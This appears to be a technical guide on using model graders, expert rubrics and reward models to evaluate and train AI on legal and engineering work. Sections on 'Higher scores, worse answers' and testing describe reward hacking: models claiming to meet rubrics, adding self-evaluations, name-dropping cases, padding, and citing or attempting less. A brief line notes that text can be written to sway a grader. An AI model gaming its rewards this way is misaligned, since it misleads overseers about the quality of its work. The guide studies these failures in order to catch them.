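Regular audits show whether the correction still holds. Suppose experts re-mark 50 random outputs a month and normally disagree with the grader on 12%. They would disagree on eleven or more by chance in about one month in 31, but in about two months out of three if that rate doubled. The developer should also repeat the full comparison whenever the grader changes, since Nagl cites model updates that shifted a grader's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The developer should do the same when the model that writes the memos changes, because the new version may make different mistakes.

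### Can a model grader replace an expert?

The strongest legal evidence for model graders comes from *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 413 US legal research questions. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and the yes-or-no criteria for marking the answers. Before choosing a grader, the researchers had three attorneys and three models mark the same 341 criteria on 45 answers. The models reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the attorneys' majority verdict, compared with 0.64 among the attorneys themselves.

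Two studies outside law support the same conclusion. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, compared three models with software engineers on 293 verdicts about programming work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria for research reports and programming. They scored each model by averaging the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that it recognised.

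| Study and task | Measure | Model graders | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdov and colleagues, single criteria | Kappa | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Drozdov and colleagues, whole answers | Kappa | 0.71 (chosen grader) | 0.74 |
| Heiner and colleagues, single criteria | Agreement with one engineer | 85 to 86% | 85% |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | Balanced accuracy | 94.7 (best model) | 94.5 |
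| Peng and colleagues, programming | Balanced accuracy | 89.4 (best model) | 90.5 |

The top row compares models and attorneys against different standards. Models were compared with the majority of three attorneys, which removes many individual mistakes, while attorneys were compared with one another. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the criteria, which allows a rough estimate of how often a fourth attorney would match the majority. If the attorneys' mistakes were random, each attorney was right about 91% of the time, and a fourth would match the majority about 89% of the time. If the mistakes were all on the same hard criteria, a fourth might match it only 83% of the time. The models matched it 86.5 to 87.4% of the time, between these two estimates, so the study can't show whether they were better or worse than another attorney.

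The calculation uses the definition in the study's results table, where the 83.4% is agreement between attorneys. In the study's text, it is agreement with the majority, which would make the models' lead more impressive. On whole answers, though, the chosen grader did slightly worse than the attorneys. That comparison covered only 45 answers to 15 questions, too few to be conclusive.

The programming study makes a fairer comparison, because it measures the models and a second engineer against the same first engineer. However, when the three models agreed on a verdict, both engineers saw it before giving their own, which probably raised all the agreement figures. The engineers also chose the better of two attempts at the same task. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the first engineer on 86% of the criteria but on only 9 of 15 pairs, while the second engineer agreed on 14. With so few pairs, the gap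 could be partly due to chance.

It is also hard to see from an average where a model is weak. In the study by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on the format of research reports but 86.4 on their logic. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of AI-written appeal judgments, had four legal experts review 50 cases. The grader's scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency of the facts.

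An average over all criteria can easily hide serious errors because most criteria are met. GPT-5.4, the grader that Drozdov and colleagues chose, wrongly passed 5.6% of all criteria. The attorneys marked only about a third of the criteria as failed, so GPT-5.4 passed roughly one in six of those it should have failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about one in eleven of them.

The researchers chose GPT-5.4 because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel out, which keeps the benchmark's overall pass rate about right. A developer who corrects the pass rate with a sample of expert marks doesn't need that balance and would be safer with Gemini, which is stricter and wrongly passes about half as many failures.

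Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, use a measure that exposes this problem. They had two investment bankers judge 2,464 criteria for spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. About two thirds were met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. They therefore score graders on the unmet criteria alone, combining the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that were real. The always-"met" grader scores zero on this measure, and their own grader scored 0.864 out of 1.

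That grader can open the files and run calculations on them, which matters at least as much in engineering. In the *Vibe Building* experiment, most of the designs that a grader accepted without seeing simulation results violated the code. A grader for machine parts should likewise have the CAD file, the drawings and a solver.

### Why the rubric matters so much

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against model graders in law. It compares automatic scores with lawyers' scores for answers to questions about contracts. One off-the-shelf grader received the contract and a general instruction to judge correctness, but no rubric or reference answer. Its scores correlated with the lawyers' at 0.08 on a company's own contracts and 0.02 on a public set.

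The paper's own method, LeMAJ, splits an answer into separate statements and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then lists any important points the answer left out. The correctness score is the number of correct statements divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. With the same underlying model, LeMAJ raised the correlations to 0.26 and 0.70.

All these results come from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Typically, more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, which left little variation for measuring a correlation. LeMAJ's rounded scores matched the lawyers' on 95% of the company's answers even though the correlation was only 0.26. The public set included 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers wrote themselves, which may have been easier to spot than natural mistakes. The study shows that a general instruction can fail badly, but it provides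 little evidence of how well today's models mark with a good rubric.

The best evidence on how much a rubric helps comes from giving the same model different grading materials. In a study of German law exams that Nagl reviews, adding the marking scheme and a sample solution raised the model grader's agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. For GPT-5, the marking scheme helped more than the sample solution. However, the same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and the study used only 87 scripts. On four American law-school finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt.

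A rubric helps because the expert who writes it has already done much of the legal work. A grader can apply the criterion "states that *Dobbs* (2022) overruled *Casey*" by finding that statement in the memo, but it would have to know the law to decide whether the memo is "legally correct". Nagl reports that without a reference answer, model graders agree with experts only on questions the graders can answer themselves.

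This also means a rubric helps little with errors its author didn't foresee. Even the right criteria don't guarantee a sound verdict, as the Polish examination showed.

Programs can cover some of the remaining gaps. Drozdov and colleagues fail any answer with a link that is invalid or doesn't lead to the cited authority. Of all answers, 4.3% met every criterion but failed this check. On a question about leased refrigerated trailers, the model Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited no authority, so its answer failed.

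### Which outputs still go to experts

Experts should still mark every output that could do serious harm if the grader wrongly passed it, such as a lift rope design or a memo that affects whether someone goes to prison. The grader's average accuracy matters little in these cases, because the harm from one mistake can outweigh the expert time saved.

They should also mark outputs on which the grader is uncertain. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide, but some signs are easy to check:

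- The verdict changes when the grader runs again.
- The total is close to the pass mark.
- The grader can't apply one of the criteria.
- The grader quotes a passage that isn't in the output.

To catch some of the grader's mistakes, the developer has it quote the passage that meets each criterion, and a program searches the output for the quotation. If the program can't find it, the grader made a mistake, so the developer runs the grader again or sends the output to an expert, without deducting points. Even when the program finds the passage, the grader may still have misread it, for example by crediting a memo for a rule that the memo quotes only to reject.

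Experts also need to review outputs that take an unfamiliar approach. A memo may rest on a sound procedural point that the rubric doesn't mention, or a bracket may carry its load through a rib that the reference design doesn't have. Nagl found no study that had tested a legal grader on defensible alternative arguments, and in the Thai bar study no model grader consistently matched the dissenting examiner. A developer can ask the grader to flag any output whose reasoning or layout doesn't match the rubric for expert review, whatever score the grader would give it.

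None of these rules catches a grader that is confidently wrong, so the random audit has to include outputs that looked straightforward. Someone can also write text to influence the model that grades it, which is another reason to keep auditing.

The time saved depends on how many outputs the rules send to experts. If the rules send 500 of the 5,000 and the experts audit another 200 at random, the work takes 233 hours instead of 1,667. The audit sample has to come from the 4,500 outputs that the grader marked, and the correction applies only to those.

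Enguehard and colleagues report time savings of up to 50% on their own contracts and 30% on the public set. They cleared an answer without review if LeMAJ found no incorrect statements and gave it a relevance score of at least 0.80 or 0.85, depending on the set. On a calculus exam that Nagl cites, humans had to mark about 70% of the items before the combined result was as accurate as human marking.

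### Rubrics drafted by models

Rubrics make model graders more useful, but they take experts a long time to write. Each item in *Legal Research Bench* took about four attorney-hours for the question, answer, sources and criteria. Having a model draft the criteria could save much of that time.

Asking a model for a rubric without showing it examples doesn't work well. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), a small open model, Qwen3-14B, wrote criteria for health and research questions that matched the experts' criteria poorly. When the model first received expert rubrics for similar questions, its criteria matched the experts' more closely and separated good answers from bad ones better. A legal or engineering team with a library of expert rubrics could use it in the same way.

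*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder part of the job: working out the right answer that each criterion should require. In this system for financial research, experts write general guidance once and screen a bank of 200 kinds of task. For each new question, a writer model researches the expected values, and a reviewer model from another company reopens every source and recalculates every value. Code then checks the points and the sources' dates. If the rubric still fails a check, a human steps in.

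The researchers counted how many of the experts' criteria the generated rubrics matched, including the expected value.

| Set of questions | FinAutoRubric | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 60.8% | 32.5% |
| FrontierFinance | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 80.8% | 46.4% |

The simpler methods covered 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria when a match didn't have to include the value, so they could often name what to check without giving the right answer. In law, such a rubric might say "cites the controlling decision" without naming *Dobbs*, leaving the grader to find the decision. Much of FinAutoRubric's advantage came from the reviews. Without them, its result on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 41.9%.

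Three of the company's analysts also compared the generated and expert rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. Their preference may reflect a view of good research that they share with the company, but some of the expert rubrics did contain confirmed errors. On the same answers, scores from the two sets of rubrics differed by 19 to 22 points out of 100 on average, enough to change many verdicts at a fixed pass mark.

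All this is only indirect evidence for law and engineering. A model can look up a company's revenue in a filing, but it has to interpret a court's holding, and the right fatigue strength depends on how someone will use the part.

Nagl concludes that generated rubrics for legal work still fall short of expert ones, though the generated rubrics compared so far were written without a reference solution. The closest legal test used Korean bar-exam questions and rubrics that a model drafted from experts' solutions. Attorneys reviewed 27% of those rubrics. Scores from the rubrics correlated with attorneys' scores at about 0.8, or 0.7 on hard questions, while the attorneys' own scores correlated with each other at 0.93 on easy questions. The study didn't include a fully expert-written rubric for comparison, so it can't show how much using a model to draft the rubrics reduced accuracy.

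For now, the safest approach is for an expert to write the solution and a model to draft criteria from it. The draft should show which criteria come from the solution and which the model added. The expert can then concentrate on what the solution doesn't contain, especially the weights, the defensible alternatives and the list of disqualifying errors.

### Models that help experts find errors

A model can also help an expert without giving a verdict, which is relatively safe because the expert has no model verdict to defer to. Enguehard and colleagues had two legal experts score 150 answers by hand and again after software had split each answer into separate statements. The experts' agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, while their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. The change in scoring method may explain part of the gain, because the experts scored whole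 answers on a five-point scale by hand but labelled each statement when using the software.

Pointing out possible errors is more powerful but riskier. Suppose a lawyer working alone finds 70% of the 52 faulty memos, or about 36. The grader finds 34. If the two miss errors independently of each other, a lawyer who reads every memo and also checks the grader's warnings will find about 47. A lawyer who reads only the flagged passages will find 34 at most, fewer than when working alone.

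False warnings, which made up about half of GPT-5's flags in the LePhantomCite test, can mislead experts too. A tired reviewer may start accepting warnings without checking them, or ignoring all of them. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether examiners correct a model when it confidently gives a wrong legal answer.

The simplest protection is to have experts record their own verdict before they see the model's. They can then change it if the model has found something they missed, and the developer keeps both versions. This is useful because either can be wrong. The review of the American law-school finals examined the largest differences between the professor's grades and the model's and found mistakes by both. Each warning should also link to the passage and source behind it so that the expert can check it directly.

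A developer can measure how much experts defer to a model's warnings by hiding the warnings on a random fifth of the items and adding a few false ones to the rest. If experts accept most of the false warnings, or find fewer of the errors the model didn't flag when warnings are shown than when they are hidden, the warnings are making them less careful. Experts who mark the sample used to test a grader shouldn't see any model verdicts. Otherwise, some of the measured agreement may come from experts copying the grader.

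## Training a model on expert feedback and testing the result

To train a model on expert judgements, a developer can fit a reward model to experts' choices, use rubric scores directly as rewards, or have the model imitate outputs that experts have corrected.

| Route | Data it needs | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fitted to a reward model | Many pairs of outputs for the same task, each with an expert's choice | The reward model learns something that merely accompanies quality, such as length |
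| Rubric scores as rewards | A rubric for each task and a grader that can apply it | The model collects the easy points and neglects the hard ones |
| Corrections as examples | Complete outputs that an expert would sign | The model learns the wording of good work without the research behind it |

### Learning from experts' choices

A developer who has fitted a reward model to experts' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula should check that it usually predicts their choices on tasks not used in the fitting before training on its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one.

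Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) show how length can distort this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They used DPO to train models to tell a good legal answer from a bad one. Their 1,220 pairs came from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with ten passages, and in half the versions none of them contained the answer, so the correct response was to decline.

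An answer is usually scored by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its words. These are all negative, so every extra word lowers the total. An answer of 50 words averaging −1.0 scores −50, while one of 100 words averaging −0.8 scores −80, even though its words are more likely on average. Dividing by length removes this length bias from the score, but the training pairs can still contain it. The best results came from balancing the lengths in the legal pairs and adding pairs from outside law, which raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. But a model, not lawyers, labelled these pairs, and accuracy at choosing between two answers doesn't show that a model can write better ones.

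A developer may not need to train a legal reward model. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best purpose-built reward model. Much of that gap is probably due to size, because a reward model built on the small Qwen3-8B scored 78.1% and Qwen3-8B itself scored 75.7%. Training reward models on legal data brought only "limited and inconsistent gains". Giving Opus 4.7 a reference answer raised its accuracy to 91.8%. The preferred answers were a third longer on average, so a judge that simply favored longer answers would also have done fairly well. For a developer with only a few hundred expert choices, it makes sense to first try a strong general model with an expert's reference answer.

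### When expert labels are 1% of the data

Expert comparisons are scarce, so developers often mix them with generic ones. In a set of 1,000 expert and 99,000 generic comparisons, the expert ones carry 1% of the weight. Counting each expert comparison 20 times raises that to 20,000 / 119,000, or about 17%. But it also multiplies the experts' errors, so 50 wrong choices would count as 1,000. The repeats add no new information, so the reward model may memorise the 1,000 examples instead of learning what they have in common.

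The overall share matters less than which answers the generic labels favor on the points that need an expert. Suppose 2,000 of the generic comparisons pair a polished memo that misuses a case with a plainer, correct one, and the generic raters chose the correct memo 40% of the time. Suppose also that experts judged another 200 such pairs and chose the correct memo 95% of the time.

| How the developer combines the labels | Choices that favour the correct memo |
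|---|---|
| Each choice counts once | (800 + 190) / 2,200 = 45% |
| Each expert choice counts 3 times | (800 + 570) / 2,600 = 53% |
| Each expert choice counts 20 times | (800 + 3,800) / 6,000 = 77% |
| Only the expert choices count | 190 / 200 = 95% |

In the first row, the reward model learns to score the misused case higher. Counting each expert label three times is just enough to reverse that, but dropping the 2,000 generic labels works best. This loses no useful information about the citation, because those raters couldn't judge it. The developer can keep the generic labels for questions such as tone and clarity.

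If some weighting is still necessary, the developer can try several weights and keep the one that best predicts a separate set of expert choices. The developer has to set those choices aside before repeating any comparisons, or copies of the same comparison will end up in both training and testing.

Weights can also vary between experts. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a model on direct labels, rather than choices, that accounts for each annotator's expertise. The method requires only a record of who gave each label. Without a set of known answers, however, a method like this may treat a well-reasoned dissenter, such as the Thai examiner who insisted on the missing statute, as an unreliable annotator.

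### Learning from corrections

Training a model to imitate a corrected memo makes each word in the memo more likely, given the words before it. If a lawyer changes 30 words in a 1,000-word memo that a model wrote, 97% of the training text is still model-written. The developer can give the changed words more weight, or use the original and the correction as a pair for DPO.

A corrected memo also contains only the citation, not the research that led to it. The lawyer may have found *Dobbs* by running *Casey* through a citator and reading the later decision. A model that learns to write confident page citations without learning to look them up may invent them. The training examples should therefore include the lawyer's searches and the passages the lawyer relied on.

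The evidence on training models to imitate example answers is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on expert answers to medical questions, and it did worse than every model they trained with rewards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which used the same medical benchmark, imitating answers from a public dataset worked better than training on a weighted rubric score. The two experiments used different models and example answers, so the quality of the examples may explain the difference in results.

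### Rubric scores as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote. They tested it on 1,000 others. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

| What the model trained on | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
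| The grader's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for the grader | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark. In the paper's other experiments, this method did slightly better overall than adding up marks for each criterion.

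The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, provided the model had a reference answer. This suggests that the expert's knowledge mattered more than who turned it into criteria. Yang and colleagues caution that this result may not hold in fields where experts dispute the reference answers, as they often do in law. The score was 34.9% with only the essential criteria, 37.2% with the full rubric and 38.8% with the full rubric without its importance labels, so elaborate weights may not be worth an expert's time.

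These results have a serious weakness, though, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. If the model had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, its test score would have risen along with its rewards.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Reward models had this problem before rubrics became popular. In a 2023 experiment described in *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that training against a reward model for too long lowers quality as measured by a more reliable reward model. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that models trained on the approval of hurried human raters became better at convincing the raters without becoming more accurate. Researchers tried combining several reward models, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Rubrics looked like a better solution because they state what the output should contain.

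Models learned to exploit rubrics as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, He and colleagues saw models add long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. Their scores fell when a grader marked them again with instructions to ignore such claims. After 600 training steps in one of the paper's runs, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric could no longer separate them.

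Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the improvement was real. They trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria on which the model had just begun to earn credit were unanimously judged unmet by three frontier models.

| Grader used in training | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
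|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21% | 19 to 28% |

Under the weak grader, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training score kept rising. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their grader.

The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it only touched on the right topic. A legal grader might accept any mention of *Dobbs* as a statement that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*. Limiting each criterion to one requirement should help with the first kind of mistake.

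Even with the strong grader, medical training appeared to improve answers overall only when the judges had the rubric. Frontier models given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. All the judges were models and each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

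*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating clearly when someone needs emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other material. The paper attributes the decline to the way rubric points are added up.

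Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to see what the reward would encourage. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can run the same test on a legal or engineering rubric in an afternoon, for example by adding a case name without discussing the case or by deleting the sentence that limits the conclusion.

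They then kept the criteria but grouped them, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This raised the result on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Adding conditions that void a whole group's points, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Neither cutting the length of the answers by 42% (27.1) nor changing the weights (25.3) made much difference.

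Grouping works because it increases the reward for improving on the hard criterion. Suppose three criteria are worth 10 points each, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. If the points are added separately, raising the success rate on any criterion by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the expected score. If the model earns the 30 points only by meeting all three, the expected score is 30 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, assuming the criteria are independent. The same improvement then adds 0.054 points on an easy criterion and 0.243 on the hard one. For the abortion memo, the group could be stating the current test, applying it and citing a decision that is still good law.

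Even the best version stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because the untrained model gave cautious answers that missed most of the detailed criteria. A model, not physicians, judged these answers. Grouping reduces the problem, but the results still need checking during training.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical way to do that. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family both mark the model's answers to unfamiliar tasks. A growing gap between their marks is a warning. The method also drops some criteria at random at each step, so the rubric varies during training. A developer who tries this should always keep the criteria for disqualifying errors. For legal and engineering work, experts should also mark a few dozen answers at each major checkpoint, because both model graders can miss the same errors.

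### When a computed check should be a hard condition

A computed check should override the expert score when its result is reliable and a failure would make the output unusable however good the rest is. Both conditions hold when a solver finds a part too weak for the loads in the brief, or when a citation's volume and page lead to a different case. A citation's absence from a database is not reliable enough evidence, since about one in ten genuine citations were missing from CourtListener. If the reward treated every missing citation as false, the model would learn to avoid less famous cases.

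The simplest hard condition sets the reward to 0 after a failure. But early in training, every output in a group may fail, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal and colleagues faced a similar problem with their pass-or-fail reward, which gave differing scores in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% for their combined reward. They made their automatic checks lower the search score, but never to zero.

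For a bracket that needs a factor of safety of at least 1.5, the reward could be

- 0.2 + 0.8s if the bracket passes, where s is the expert-based score from 0 to 1
- 0.2 × (computed factor / 1.5) if it fails.

No failing bracket can then outscore a passing one, but the model still gets a higher reward as a failing bracket gets closer to the limit. The bracket that scored 85 on the earlier rubric had an actual safety factor of 0.8, so its reward would be 0.11 instead of 0.85. The program must take the load and failure mode from the engineer's brief, because otherwise the model could pass by assuming a lighter load.

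For memos, the failing range can depend on the number of false citations. But a memo with no citations would pass, so the condition should also require a source for each point of law that the task depends on.

### The missing comparison of expert and generic labels

A brief search, mostly of work on law, found no experiment in law or engineering that trained the same model on expert labels and on generic labels and compared the results. Yang and colleagues note a similar gap in research comparing choices with rubrics. Before their dataset, nobody had published both from the same experts on the same tasks, which made it hard to compare them as training signals.

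The experiment would start with 1,000 pairs of legal memos and three copies of one model.

| Copy | Labels |
|---|---|
| A | Generic raters' choices on the 1,000 pairs |
| B | Lawyers' choices on the same pairs |
| C | Generic raters' choices on as many pairs as B's budget would buy |

A lawyer's choice costs about $42 if it takes 20 minutes at $125 an hour. If a generic choice takes five minutes at $20 an hour, it costs $1.67, and copy C gets 25,000 pairs. Comparing A with B shows whether expertise improves the labels, while comparing B with C shows whether the expertise is worth the money.

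If lawyers and generic raters make the same choice on 900 of the 1,000 pairs, only the other 100 can make A and B differ. The researchers should therefore measure agreement first and include plenty of pairs in which the better-written memo misuses a case. They should also train each copy several times, because two runs on the same data can give different models.

A new group of lawyers would then count the memos with a disqualifying error. The test needs about 325 memos from each copy of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of memos with such an error from 20% to 12%. An engineering version could compare brackets in the same way, with an engineer setting the loads and a solver then checking the strength.

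### Testing the trained model

The test should use tasks that share no cases, client documents or reference designs with the training data. Splitting the tasks at random isn't enough, because it could put ten memos on *Casey* in the training data and an eleventh in the test, which would give the model an advantage. The developer should also give the test tasks to the model as it was before this training, to see what the training changed.

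Experts who didn't write the rubric should mark the outputs, and they should first judge each output without seeing the rubric. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, this reversed the result. The developer should remove model names, format all outputs the same way and put them in random order. Dücker and colleagues used a good marking procedure in which two bankers worked independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.82, then a senior reviewer settled disagreements and corrected mistakes.

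The report should count errors by severity. Suppose the experts mark 200 memos from each model.

| Errors found | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualifying | 24 | 30 |
| Serious | 60 | 35 |
| Minor | 240 | 95 |
| Total | 324 | 160 |

The total has halved, but the number of disqualifying errors has risen by six. That increase could be chance, but the developer still has no grounds for claiming that the memos are safer to rely on.

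A model can also make fewer errors by attempting less. Suppose the old model gave ten citations per memo, one of them wrong, and the new model gives four per memo, with one wrong citation in every five memos. The error rate per citation has fallen from 10% to 5%, but the number of correct citations per memo has fallen from 9 to 3.8. If a memo has eight points that need a source, at least half of them now lack one.

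| Possible evasion | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Fewer citations | The share of points needing a source that have a correct one |
| Vaguer claims | The number of claims specific enough to be wrong |
| More refusals | How often the model declines a question that its sources answer |
| Padding | The length, and how early the main conclusion appears |
| Oversized parts | The weight, and the share of parts above the maximum factor of safety |
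| Easier assumptions | The stated loads and failure modes, compared with an engineer's |

The legal questions from Franzone and colleagues are a useful template for testing refusals, because each question appears both with and without the passage that answers it. A good model answers when the passage is included and declines when it is missing, while a model that has only become more cautious declines in both cases.

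The developer should also test abilities that the training did not target. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, imitation raised the HealthBench score of the larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 31.4 to 40.4 and improved its writing scores, but its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 42.9% to 31.0%.
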